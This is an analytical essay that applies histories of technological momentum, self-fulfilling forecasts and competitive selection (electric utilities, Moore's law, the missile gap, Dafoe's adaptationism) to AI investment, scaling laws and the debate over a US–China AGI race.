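For decades, better technology had made up for electric utilities' rising labour and material costs. By 1973, when the energy crisis made fuel more expensive, it could no longer do so. Interest rates also rose, which hurt the utilities because they borrowed heavily. After cutting prices for generations, they asked for increases, and their customers turned against them and used less electricity. From 1973 to 2003, consumption grew by only about 2.4 percent a year, a rate at which it doubles in 29 years. A utility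 that kept building huge power stations on the old assumptions could finish one and find nobody to buy the power.

The Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 (PURPA), one of five energy laws that President Carter had proposed, opened electricity generation to producers other than the utilities. One obscure section encouraged *cogeneration*, in which a plant makes electricity and then uses the leftover steam for an industrial process. The law required utilities to buy this power at a price that reflected what they saved by not producing it themselves. Cogeneration plants were often less than a tenth of the size of the utilities' own units, but they used 50 percent or more of the energy in their fuel. The law also helped wind and solar producers. By 2002 wind power cost under 5 cents a kilowatt-hour on average, which compared well with power from conventional plants.

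The small producers damaged the utilities' best argument for monopoly. If a small company could make electricity as cheaply as a large one, generation was not a natural monopoly, and there was no obvious reason to shield the utilities from competition. In 1992 Congress allowed states to open their networks to competitors, and 23 states had passed laws for retail competition by September 2001. Bankers, manufacturers and universities found they could work with the new companies instead of the utilities. Companies other than utilities controlled 1.5 percent of American generating capacity in 1992 and 34.7 percent in 2003.

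That rise overstates how much the equipment changed, because utilities sold many existing power stations to other companies in those years, and the large plants mostly stayed in place. Some of the old advantages also survived. Utilities could charge high exit fees to customers who wanted to generate their own power, and old coal plants were exempt from the Clean Air Act of 1970, which often made them cheaper to run than new plants.

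The plateau, the crisis and the law came within about fifteen years of one another, so it is hard to say which mattered most, but their order suggests it was the law. In response to the plateau alone, managers only went back to smaller units of the same kind, and when costs rose, they asked regulators for higher prices. They lost control of generation after the law had given their rivals a market. Congress hadn't planned this. Hirsh and Sovacool rank the effects on power companies as the least intended of anything in Carter's five laws.

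### Does "momentum" explain anything?

A sceptic could say that "momentum" is only a grander word for persistence. If a system keeps growing, the historian says it had momentum, and if it stops, that the momentum ran out, so neither statement could turn out to be false. The Society Pages objects instead that momentum implies movement, while the result is often closer to paralysis. It quotes a software engineer who was slowed down because everything he wrote had to build on Windows or other existing products. Programmers call this "legacy" or "lock-in", which may be better terms.

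Hughes could reply that people can look for momentum before they know the outcome, because in 1994 he listed its components as acquired skill and knowledge, special-purpose machines, enormous physical structures and bureaucracy. He also made a testable claim, that a system may return to its earlier shape if only its technical parts change. The utilities give this some support, since they carried on much as before until the law and their supporters changed as well.

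But the list doesn't show how long a system will keep going. An observer in 1965 who found every item on it in the electricity industry would have expected many more years of cheap growth, yet the industry was asking for price rises within about a decade. Shields tries to make the idea more exact with a "momentum profile", which describes how much momentum a system has, what its goals are and which forces are pushing for and against them. These questions are sensible, but the profile provides no common unit for adding up things as different as a power station and a degree course.

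Hughes also studied systems that had succeeded. Sovacool, Lovell and Ting (2018), in *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, warn that theories of this kind may underemphasise conflict and failure. They add later stages to his account, in which a mature system adapts, its managers face challenges to their control, and it may eventually decline, as America's electric streetcars did. Momentum is therefore more useful for identifying who would resist a change, and what they would lose, than for forecasting. It doesn't account for people who continue only because they expect everyone else to, which is a separate cause of persistence.

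### What depends on AI's growth

By this checklist, AI had a lot of momentum in late 2026, most obviously in capital spending. In September, Connor Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* cited a projection that this spending would reach as much as 2.5 percent of American GDP in 2027. Cutting it by a fifth from that level would remove spending equal to half a percent of GDP. The direct loss to American output would be smaller, because part of the money goes on imported chips, but no government would welcome it. Martin, a former Treasury official, thinks any decision by the leading developers that hurt their business would probably affect the whole economy. Politicians therefore have a stake in AI's growth even if they have no interest in the technology.

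Stock-market listings would give many more people a financial stake in AI's growth. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public at valuations of more than a trillion dollars, though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety concerns would delay its listing. Pension funds and ordinary savers could then own shares directly and would lose money if growth disappointed, so their interest in AI would be roughly like that of the holding companies' investors in electricity. AI shares fell in the week after the heads of the leading companies called for a slowdown, which suggests that investors already regard restraint as bad news.

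The companies are also committing themselves to buildings and equipment. Modern Power Systems, a trade publication, reports that the five largest technology companies are expected to increase their capital spending by 75 percent in 2026, largely because of very large data centres. The International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* describes tight supplies of gas turbines, transformers and advanced chips. A manufacturer that builds a factory to meet this demand will want the orders to continue, as General Electric did.

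The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projected that data centres' electricity use would rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, or around 3 percent of the world's electricity. That is growth of about 14 percent a year. As a rough comparison, American electricity consumption grew by 12 percent a year between 1900 and 1920, during the utilities' own early growth. Data centres focused on AI are growing faster than the rest, and the IEA expects their electricity use to triple by 2030.

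The comparison is imperfect because data centres do many things besides AI and the AI figure is a projection. But data centres' electricity demand did rise by 17 percent in 2025, according to Modern Power Systems, compared with 3 percent for electricity demand overall, even though each AI task was using less energy than before. Insull had similarly found that making something cheaper could increase the total amount people bought.

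Large structures can also attract new uses. Hughes compared the dam at Muscle Shoals in Alabama to a magnetic field that drew in plans and projects suited to it. The owner of a half-empty data centre has already paid for it and will look for something to run there. Some of the demand for AI in the 2030s may therefore come from people trying to fill data centres planned in 2026.

### Do grid limits slow AI down?

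Projects totalling more than 2,500 gigawatts are waiting for grid connections worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. The total includes wind farms, solar farms and batteries as well as data centres, so it doesn't measure the delays to AI alone. But the IEA also reports that the growing number of data-centre projects is straining planning and regulatory systems, which delays grid connections and other approvals.

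This will slow construction, but the bottleneck may be what Hughes called a reverse salient, which attracts engineers and money, rather than a sign that the system is losing momentum. The IEA estimates that better grid equipment and more flexible rules could make room for up to 1,600 gigawatts of the waiting projects in the near term. The utilities solved such problems for decades before they met some they couldn't, and even then their supporters left only after prices had stopped falling. If AI developers have to ration computing power and charge more for it, that would be a more serious sign of lost momentum than a long queue.

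### What could people redirect cheaply?

A data centre can be switched to different work fairly easily. IG Farben had a plant for making petrol, so it needed someone to buy petrol. The owner of AI chips has more choice, since the chips that train a frontier model can also run an older model, test one for dangerous behaviour or help to design drugs. A company that moved half its chips from training to safety research would not have to scrap any of them. It would give up the income it expected from new models and might lose customers to a rival, but those losses would come from competition rather than from the equipment.

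Data centres are also cheap to change before they are built. While a project still needs a grid connection and planning approval, a public authority can set conditions on where it goes, what electricity it uses and who pays for the new lines. London's local authorities had similar power over electricity companies, and their example suggests that such power can last for decades but also be expensive for the public. Changes are much harder after construction, because a gas turbine or a transmission line can last for thirty years or more.

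Chips last a much shorter time than power stations, perhaps five years before better ones replace them, so their owners have to keep deciding whether to buy more. A utility that opened a power station in 1965 could run it into the 1990s without making that decision again. In this respect AI has less momentum than electric power had, despite the size of the spending.

*Momentum*, an essay on Hughes's idea, argues that societies should make early choices with great care, because a seemingly minor decision can have immense consequences over generations. It mentions the French car industry, which began by making small numbers of luxury vehicles and racing cars and came to involve about a fifth of the economy. The advice is good but hard to follow, since the essay also concedes that governments often could not have foreseen the results of private decisions. It may be more practical to delay the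 longest-lasting commitments, such as a new gas plant for a single data centre, until more is known about how people will use AI.

Some parts of AI development would be very expensive or impossible to reverse. Nobody can take back the published methods for training AI models, or the models that companies have already released for anyone to download. Total spending is also hard to reduce deliberately, because a trillion-dollar valuation makes sense only if investors expect a great deal of growth. A company that planned to grow slowly would have to tell its shareholders that they had paid too much for their shares.

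But investors can change their minds quickly. The IEA says that the pace of data-centre growth will be sensitive to market sentiment, including expectations about returns. A crash could stop construction within months, whereas the utilities' rivals needed about twenty-five years after PURPA to control a third of generating capacity. But a crash would not steer AI in any particular direction. When telecommunications companies collapsed in the early 2000s, their fibre-optic cables stayed in the ground, and other firms later bought access to them cheaply. Data centres would also remain if their first owners failed, and the buyers would decide what to run in them.

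## Can belief in progress, or in a race, bring it about?

A *technological trajectory* is a persistent pattern of improvement along one dimension, such as faster chips or more accurate missiles. MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, argued that a trajectory is a self-fulfilling prophecy that continues partly because engineers, managers and investors believe it will.

The textbook case of a self-fulfilling prophecy is a bank run. Depositors hear a false rumour that the bank is unsound, they all withdraw their money, and the bank fails. MacKenzie followed the sociologist Barry Barnes in thinking such prophecies normal, though social scientists have sometimes treated them as pathological, because money works only while people expect others to accept it. It is reasonable to accept a banknote, and it may also be reasonable for an engineer to plan around an expected trend.

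### Are trajectories natural?

The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter wrote of "natural trajectories" of technology, meaning that engineers tend to begin each search where the last one ended. A drug company that has found a useful compound looks for similar ones, and an aircraft maker alters a few parts of a successful design. Another economist, Giovanni Dosi, wrote that an established path "shows a momentum of its own".

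MacKenzie thought the word "natural" confused two ideas, what people do as a matter of course and what happens according to nature. The metaphor of a trajectory made the confusion worse. Someone who throws a stone chooses its direction, but after that only physical forces act on it. If technologies were like this, people would choose a path once and have no control afterward. He accepted that persistent patterns have momentum but denied that the momentum is ever their own, because people have to keep making the decisions that continue them. Hughes had reached much the same view of technical systems.

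MacKenzie had some sympathy with the economists, who were reacting against their colleagues' assumption that markets could shape technology in any way. But he objected that calling a pattern natural discourages people from asking why it persists.

### How engineers use an expected trend

MacKenzie's best evidence comes from supercomputers. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, people in the industry broadly agreed on how quickly the machines would get faster, for example by a factor of ten every five years. Designers used such estimates to judge how fast their next machine had to be to compete. The designer of the ETA10 told MacKenzie that he had decided it must be ten times as fast as its predecessor. A chip expert advised him that better chips would probably make it about four times as fast. He planned to get the remaining factor of 2.5 by using several processors at once.

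The forecast also kept designers from aiming too high. They could have tried for a twentyfold gain, but such a machine would have been more likely to fail and more expensive, and customers bought few machines priced above $20 million. The expected rate of progress gave designers a goal that was neither too cautious nor too risky.

This explains well why the ETA10's designer aimed at ten rather than six or twenty. It is weaker evidence about the whole industry, because MacKenzie had not managed to interview Seymour Cray, the most famous supercomputer designer, or any of the Japanese designers, though he thought they reasoned similarly. The plan also needed chips that were four times as fast, and the computer company's expectations alone could not produce them.

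But chip makers had a forecast too. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild, observed that the number of components on the most advanced chips had been doubling every year, and predicted that this would continue for another ten years. At that rate, a chip with 64 components in 1965 would have about 65,000 in 1975. *Moore's law*, as people came to call it, helped companies planning a chip to sell in two years' time guess what their rivals would be selling by then. MacKenzie reported that belief in the law helped justify building factories that cost about $1 billion each. The factories then produced the denser chips, which gave the next investors a reason to believe in the law.

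A prediction is easier to fulfil if people can revise it when it starts to fail, and Moore's law was less fixed than its name suggests. Mollick (2006) traced how Moore's prediction became a law and found that its various versions shared only a rapid rise in the number of transistors per chip. Moore himself lengthened the doubling time from one year to two in 1975, which cut the predicted increase over a decade from 1,024-fold to 32-fold.

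A more serious difficulty is that information technology was improving long before anyone believed in Moore's law. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* analyses six historical series on the storage, transmission and processing of information, and five of them go back to the nineteenth century. Belief in Moore's law can't have started those trends. It may have influenced their pace later by giving companies a target and a schedule for improvement, and the supercomputer case can't support a stronger claim than that.

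### Trends that people would rather avoid

Supercomputer customers wanted speed, but MacKenzie thought prophecies could also be self-fulfilling when many of the people involved disliked the result. Workers feared that machines would take their jobs or make their skills worthless. Some managers disliked the expense and uncertainty of new equipment, but they mechanised anyway because they assumed that other firms and countries would, and that a firm that didn't would go out of business.

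His other example is missile accuracy. Critics thought accurate missiles were dangerous because a country that could destroy its opponent's nuclear forces might be tempted to strike first. But they often felt unable to oppose greater accuracy, because they assumed that it was inevitable and that no arms control agreement could stop it. Their lack of opposition made the weapons designers' work easier.

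MacKenzie called this only one factor, and nobody knows whether opposition would have worked, since the armed forces wanted accuracy and had the money for it. But the critics may have given up too early. Designers check a guidance system by firing missiles over long distances, which other countries can observe, so a treaty limiting flight tests was at least conceivable.

### Why the expected winner often wins

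*Path dependence* means that an outcome depends on the order of early events as well as the merits of the options. The economists Brian Arthur and Paul David found that it is common where a technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. A telephone is more useful when other people have one, and a popular machine attracts more research and leads more people to learn how to use it.

Suppose two standards for video calls, A and B, don't work together. Each buyer values A at 10 and B at 12, plus 1 for every person who already uses the same standard. The first buyer would normally choose B. But if the first three buyers get A because the shop has run out of B, the fourth finds A worth 13 and B worth 12, and also chooses A. For the fifth, A is worth 14 and B is still worth 12, and the gap keeps growing, although everyone would be better off by 2 if they all used B.

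Expectations can have the same effect without a chance event at the shop. Suppose nobody has bought either standard yet, but each buyer is convinced that 100 other people will buy A. A then looks worth 110 and B only 12, so they all buy A and their expectation comes true. The same would have happened with B if they had all expected B to win.

David applied this reasoning to typewriters, arguing that a system could win merely because buyers expected it to. He and MacKenzie thought the QWERTY keyboard had won despite being an inferior layout. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis later disputed the evidence that QWERTY's main rival was faster. Keyboards may therefore be a poor example, but that doesn't affect the reasoning.

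The same arithmetic shows that belief can't always determine the outcome. If B were worth 200 on its own merits, a buyer would choose it even while expecting 100 others to choose A. MacKenzie stressed this limit, writing that many technological predictions prove false and that the material world helps determine which ones come true. In the 1960s, people widely expected airliners to keep getting faster, as they had for decades. Britain and France acted on this expectation by building Concorde, which flew at twice the speed of sound. Its noise and fuel consumption put off nearly every airline, and most passengers today fly no faster than they did in the 1960s.

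This limit makes the theory more believable but harder to test, because a historian can attribute any trend that lasted to belief and any that stopped to the material world. The supercomputer case avoids this problem because MacKenzie could point to a particular decision that the designer would have made differently with a different forecast.

### Are AI's scaling laws a prophecy?

AI developers plan around *scaling laws*, which are measured relations between the computing power used to train a model and the model's performance. Researchers find them by training models of many sizes and fitting a curve to the results. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, describe the returns as log-linear, meaning that each further step of improvement requires multiplying the computing power. For example, if ten times the computing power lowered a model's error rate by a tenth, halving the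 errors would take between six and seven such increases, or roughly four million times the computing power.

A scaling curve relates an AI model's performance to the computing power used to train it. Anyone with enough chips can check the curve by training another model, and their beliefs don't affect the result. Moore's law relates progress to the calendar, so it depends on companies deciding to pay for the next step in time. A forecast that AI models will be far better by 2028 also depends on companies' decisions, because it combines the measured curve with a guess about how much computing power they will buy before then. They will buy more if they expect scaling to be profitable.

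This second part can be self-fulfilling. Many developers hope to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a system at least as good as people at most intellectual work. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes how expectations of AGI have led to physical projects such as Stargate, a $500 billion American programme that its supporters say is needed to stay competitive. If the programme leads to better models, its backers will take them as proof of the forecast.

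The investors' belief in AI progress can help bring that progress about, but it also has some evidence behind it. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI hype*, companies that supply AI report more interest than they can meet. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that for at least a decade developers have been able to improve performance steadily by using more data and computing power.

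Belief may even affect the scaling curve over time. Engineers who expect scaling to work design their chips, software and training methods for it, so their approach improves while others get less attention. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that opinion in China is more varied than in Silicon Valley. Two prominent Chinese scientists, Zhu Songchun and Andrew Yao, argue that true AGI must be able to interact with the physical world. If researchers who share their view had received most of the money, robots might now look like the natural path to AGI, though nobody knows whether robotics would have advanced as far as language models have.

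A competitor's success can also change what engineers believe is possible. Researchers had long speculated that a model would do better if it used more computing power to reason before answering. OpenAI disclosed little about its methods when it released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, but Arbel and Tokson note that the release itself showed competitors that the approach worked. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1. Part of what DeepSeek gained from o1 was probably confidence that the effort would succeed.

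### The missile gap

DeepSeek could test o1 for itself, but governments often have to act on beliefs about a rival that they can't check. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket its engineers had designed to carry a nuclear warhead to America. Many American officials concluded that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in intercontinental missiles, and some intelligence analysts estimated that it would have as many as 500 by the early 1960s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign.

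The missile gap was in America's favour. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, American intelligence estimated that the country had between 10 and 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles. Kennedy had already asked Congress for money to speed up the Minuteman and Polaris missile programmes, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union, now well behind, secretly shipped shorter-range missiles to Cuba in 1962. Later in the decade it built intercontinental missiles until it had more than the United States.

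So the Americans feared a Soviet build-up, armed against it and eventually faced one. The false belief probably made both sides build sooner, and the estimates frightened people for about four years before anyone could refute them. But the belief wasn't the only cause. American leaders kept expanding their forces after they had learned that the gap didn't exist, so they must have had other reasons, such as the promises they had made and pressure from the air force. Soviet leaders would probably have wanted more missiles in any case.

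### Is China racing to build AGI?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, raised a similar worry about AI. They discussed the risks of race rhetoric and of an actual race, which might lead developers to neglect safety and make conflict between countries more likely. They thought the rhetoric had some basis, since companies were competing for a limited number of talented researchers and China had announced in 2017 that it aimed to become a world leader in AI by 2030.

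Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh later became much more critical of the story itself. His essay *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) is about the claim that China is racing the United States to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) in order to dominate the world. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that some of these people probably believe it, while others may be exaggerating the threat.

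Much of the evidence comes from China's own plans. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national strategy for AI, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to get industries to use AI, above all to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 includes only a cautious line about exploring ways to develop general AI. The government has made no concerted move to centralise the country's computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would probably require. China's top economic planners have compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, technologies that benefit a country when they are widely used, regardless of who had them first.

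In an article for The Wire China, *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke add that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is near. The heads of DeepSeek and some other Chinese companies say they want to build it, but their companies have far less money than U.S. ones. Zhipu AI, one of these Chinese companies, had raised about $2 billion in total, according to Transformer, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

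These sources are less independent than they look, because the Transformer article is based largely on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh. Public plans also reveal little about secret projects. Rendall and colleagues say only that China is not obviously racing "at any rate in public". But they see less secrecy and looser control of technology than in the nuclear arms race. Two of them had already written in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that no race to AGI was under way.

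The story of a Chinese threat has been useful to many Americans. In 2017, according to Transformer, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officers of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that his company, OpenAI, would need billions of dollars of public money to compete with it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of a Californian bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety warned that it would let China take the lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a widely read essay that year arguing that the survival of the free world was at stake, and soon afterwards started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. These interests are a good reason to check the claims, but they do not make the claims false.

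### The case that the race is real

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think American companies are racing one another to AGI and using China as the justification. A working paper from the Hoover Institution (2026) also describes a race among the companies, but adds a second, "barely controlled" race between the United States and China. The oiip, an Austrian institute for international affairs, likewise describes AI as "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the two countries.

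One argument for this view applies whatever China wants now. According to an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, the first country to build AGI would gain an enormous advantage, so each government would rather launch an unsafe system than let the other go first. If the advantage is that large, a government that isn't racing today has good reason to start as soon as it notices. Aschenbrenner expected this to happen. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his warning that things "could start looking very different" once the Chinese Communist Party mobilises.

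Arbel and Tokson doubt that the prize is so large, because the AI race has no finish line and rivals can copy discoveries. They cite Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models, to train their own models on the answers. A country that comes first gains less if its rivals can copy it within months. Arbel and Tokson concede that the leaders in stealth aircraft and advanced chip-making machines have stayed ahead for decades, but attribute this to factories and manufacturing skill, which are harder to copy than software. Another writer for the Lowy Institute also expects Chinese developers to follow closely if an American company builds superintelligence, and notes that the United States couldn't keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb.

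Leaks reduce the value of winning the race, but they are also evidence that some people are racing. A company that opens thousands of fake accounts to study a competitor's models badly wants to keep up. DeepSeek may therefore be racing OpenAI, in the sense that each sets its pace by the other, even if the Chinese government regards AI as something like electricity. The American warnings, however, are usually about the Chinese government.

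It is also unclear how much of China's restraint is a choice. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that with fewer advanced chips and less money, it wouldn't make sense for Chinese developers to bet everything on scaling. Supporters of the restrictions could reply that China would be racing if it had the chips, and that it is behind because America acted on the warnings.

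MacKenzie noted that some beliefs about technology undermine themselves. People who think a machine is dangerous tend to handle it carefully, which keeps it safe. A warning that China will win the race could fail to come true for a similar reason. This makes the warning very hard to refute, because its supporters can say that it worked if China falls behind and that it was correct if China catches up.

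Better evidence may come from the Trump administration's decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Ó hÉigeartaigh's account will look stronger if Chinese companies use such chips mostly to run AI services for factories and shops, and his critics' account will look stronger if they use them for ever larger attempts to build AGI. Even then, it would be hard to tell whether China had always meant to race or had decided to because Americans kept saying the two countries were in a race. Arbel and Tokson describe how the latter could happen. Each country treats the other's investment as a sign of hostile intent and invests more, which the other then sees as a sign of hostile intent too.

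There are small signs that American talk of a race affects the debate over AI inside China. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai for an AI conference in 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which begins by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance. At one meeting, according to Transformer, a Chinese participant said the plan had made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

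## Does competition push societies towards the same technologies?

Talk of a race can make rivals hurry, but competition also affects governments that don't believe the talk. A king who doubts the value of muskets is still under threat if a neighbouring king has bought ten thousand of them. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe argued that economic and military competition limits societies, over the long run, to a narrow range of technologies and institutions. He called this theory of technical change *military–economic adaptationism*.

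The mechanism is much like natural selection. Societies with different tools and forms of organisation compete for land, trade and money. Whatever gives a society more power spreads, because powerful societies conquer weaker ones or take their markets, or because the weaker ones copy them before that happens.

Imagine four kingdoms where everybody dislikes taxes. One king taxes grain to pay for a permanent army with muskets, and conquers his nearest neighbour. A third king adopts the same tax and muskets to avoid being conquered too. The fourth kingdom is protected by mountains and carries on as before. Fifty years later, most of the region has muskets and grain taxes, although the farmers hated the tax and only the first king had wanted the muskets.

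The theory doesn't require technology to have a will, because people decide on every step. The overall result can still look like fate because nobody decides on it. In a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice, Dafoe recalled an old argument against determinism, that technology merely opens a door. He replied that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Ellul had made a similar argument about rivals, but he mixed it with claims about technique pursuing its own course, which Dafoe leaves out.

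Most countries are at peace most of the time, so actual conquest can't explain much of what they adopt. Dafoe's answer is *vicarious selection*, a term he takes from a historian of aviation. Engineers test model wings in a wind tunnel rather than building aeroplanes and waiting to see which ones crash. Similarly, a defence minister can imagine losing a war and buy the weapons beforehand. This extends the theory to peacetime but makes it harder to check. Dafoe concedes that a historian could attribute the same purchases to an ideology of military greatness.

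The broader version of his theory, *sociotechnical selectionism*, covers other kinds of selection. Local taste or culture may decide which of two designs a town prefers. Economic competition limits which designs people can keep using, and military competition limits which economies survive. In his thesis, Dafoe placed the natural environment above all of these, because a society that defeats all its rivals can still ruin the land it depends on for food. Social shaping is then a special case that applies when these higher-level pressures are weak.

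### Why scale matters

When Dafoe began his doctorate at Cornell, in a department known for social studies of technology, he wanted to explain very long trends, such as the growth in civilisations' energy use. He learned that his colleagues regarded technological determinism as a straw man. He came to think that scholars' conclusions depended heavily on their methods. Scholars who studied one invention closely usually found people choosing between several possible designs, while those who compared whole societies over centuries usually found them converging.

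His explanation is that both groups are right about what they study. He compares them to scientists studying water, where one group studies the ripples made by wind and another studies the waves made by thrown rocks. A third notices that the water is highest when the Moon is overhead. The first two would be wrong to dismiss this just because they have never seen the Moon touch the water.

The comparison with tides is fair in one respect, since small variations don't disprove a larger pattern. But tide tables predict high water to within minutes, and no theory of history is nearly that precise. Some of Dafoe's long trends also measure only the most extreme case, such as the height of the tallest building or the energy use of the most powerful civilisation. Such a record can keep rising while most societies do something else, so it is poor evidence that they are converging.

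London's electricity supply is a better example. Dafoe thinks the small local systems that Hughes described survived only until they became too expensive. Local politicians' choices would stand out in a history of the 1890s, but a history of the whole century would show that London ended up with a large system like everyone else's. In the interview, Dafoe dated the change to the Second World War, but the law creating the national grid came in 1926, so if a war helped force the change, it was the First.

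### Do countries adopt technology faster when they have more rivals?

The most direct test of this pressure is Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System*. They ask why many countries sometimes adopt many technologies quickly at the same time, even though governments often protect established industries from new technologies. They argue that governments stop protecting the old industries when they are more worried about other countries.

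In their mathematical model, a government hears from firms that would lose from a new technology and consumers who would gain. It may also end up in a dispute with another country, which it is more likely to win if it has adopted the technology. A few more railways might change the outcome if the two countries are about equally strong, but not if one is ten times stronger than the other. So the model predicts that governments will support new technology more when power is spread evenly among countries.

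Milner and Solstad measure how unevenly power is spread with this index:

√[(Σπᵢ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

Here n is the number of states and πᵢ is each state's share of the world's resources, averaged over total population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel, and energy use. The index is 0 if all states have equal shares and 1 if one state has everything. With five states, one holding 60 percent and the others 10 percent each, it is 0.5. Over the past two centuries it has ranged between 0.22 and 0.42.

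They compared the index with the spread of twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. They had more than 80,000 observations, each for one technology in one country in one year. When the index fell from 0.28 to 0.24, a typical change, the use of a new technology per person grew by about 5.6 percent a year instead of 4.26 percent. At the faster rate, use doubles every 12 or 13 years instead of every 16 or 17.

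The number of observations makes this look more certain than it is, because the index has only one value a year for the whole world. Many other things changed over those 188 years. When Milner and Solstad used worldwide averages and controlled for the spread of democracy, the estimated effect of the index fell by about a third, though it remained clear. They also found that changes in the index helped to predict later changes in adoption, and not the reverse. This is evidence that the changes in the index came first, but something else could have caused both.

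Sweden's railways show how the pressure might work. The Swedish parliament had rejected state funding for railways for more than a quarter of a century when the Crimean War broke out in October 1853. Politicians had known for years that railways could move troops, but defence now seemed urgent. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared railways to fortifications, and parliament soon agreed to pay. By the early 1870s, railways took almost 15 percent of government revenue.

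The Swedish case is a good example of politicians changing their minds because of a foreign threat, but it fits the index less well. The index fell by only a third of a typical change between 1845 and 1853, which by Milner and Solstad's estimate should have sped up adoption by less than half a percentage point a year. The war itself probably mattered far more to the Swedes than the exact distribution of power.

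Milner and Solstad's work also suggests that rivalry between America and China might not speed up AI everywhere. A world dominated by two superpowers counts as concentrated, so they would expect most countries to adopt technology more slowly in it. However, their study is about the spread of existing technologies, and they found no link between concentration and the pace of invention, so it can't show whether two superpowers would invent things faster.

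### Ten thousand years of weapons

Whether societies end up with the same technologies is a separate question from how fast they develop them. Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021), in *Rise of the war machines*, studied this using Seshat, a databank of historical and archaeological evidence. They chose 35 regions worldwide, each about 100 kilometres across, and followed the 373 societies that occupied them over almost 10,000 years, up to the Industrial Revolution. For every century, they recorded which of 46 military technologies each society used, from types of armour to fortifications, and combined these into a score.

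They then looked for factors in one century that predicted the score in the next. The best predictor by far was the previous score, because societies mostly kept the weapons they had. The table shows what else mattered, in standardised units so the factors can be compared.

| Factor | Estimated effect a century later |
|---|---|
| Spread of iron and cavalry | 0.047 |
| World population | 0.039 |
| Related language to well-armed societies | 0.037 |
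| Closeness to the Silk Routes | 0.027 |
| Farm yields | 0.020, but not in every check |
| Size of the society | No consistent effect |
| Sophistication of government, money and records | No consistent effect |
| Distance from well-armed regions | No significant effect |

The regions did become more alike. The first regions to share at least ten military technologies with another region appear in central Eurasia between 3000 and 2500 BCE, and more joined them over the following millennia. Arabia had fairly small societies in the early first millennium CE, but had adopted many of the Eurasian weapons by about 300 CE, as its trade with the Roman and Persian empires grew.

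The size and government results support Dafoe's view that a society's surroundings can matter more than its internal arrangements. Turchin and colleagues had expected large, well-organised states to develop better weapons, and were surprised that they didn't. But the study didn't measure what people in these societies wanted, so it can't show that they adopted weapons against their wishes.

The researchers also did not measure competition directly. The Silk Routes carried knowledge as well as armies, so a region near them may have had better weapons because its smiths learned more, whether or not its rulers felt more threatened. World population may matter simply because more people have more ideas. One theory the study tested assumes this, with technology growing in proportion to population multiplied by existing technology. That theory would predict steady progress even in a peaceful world.

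Iron and cavalry are the best evidence that competition drove adoption. Mounted archers from the steppe seriously threatened farming societies, which responded with better armour, crossbows and walls as well as their own cavalry. But distance had no significant effect once the model included the other factors, whereas it should have mattered if fear of neighbours drove adoption generally. The databank also can't show whether a society chose to copy a weapon or had it brought by conquerors, though both count as selection by competition.

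### When is selection too weak to matter?

*Why do we need social singularity?* cites the historian Alex Roland for the view that military technologies are not inevitable and that people can resist the pressures behind them. Dafoe's theory allows for this when selection is slow. A society that starts with 1 percent of a region's wealth and grows 1 percent a year faster than the rest will take about 460 years to hold half. If it grows 10 percent a year faster, it will take less than 50. A technology with a small advantage may therefore spread so slowly that people have centuries to choose an alternative, unless rivals notice the advantage and copy the technology.

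Geography can also protect a society. Dafoe's main case is Japan, which gave up firearms for roughly two centuries until American steamships arrived in 1853. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that an island could do this far more easily than a country on the steppe. He also doubted that fear of a French invasion shapes housing policy in Britain, which has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, but he thought that warnings about falling behind an adversary strongly influenced domestic politics.

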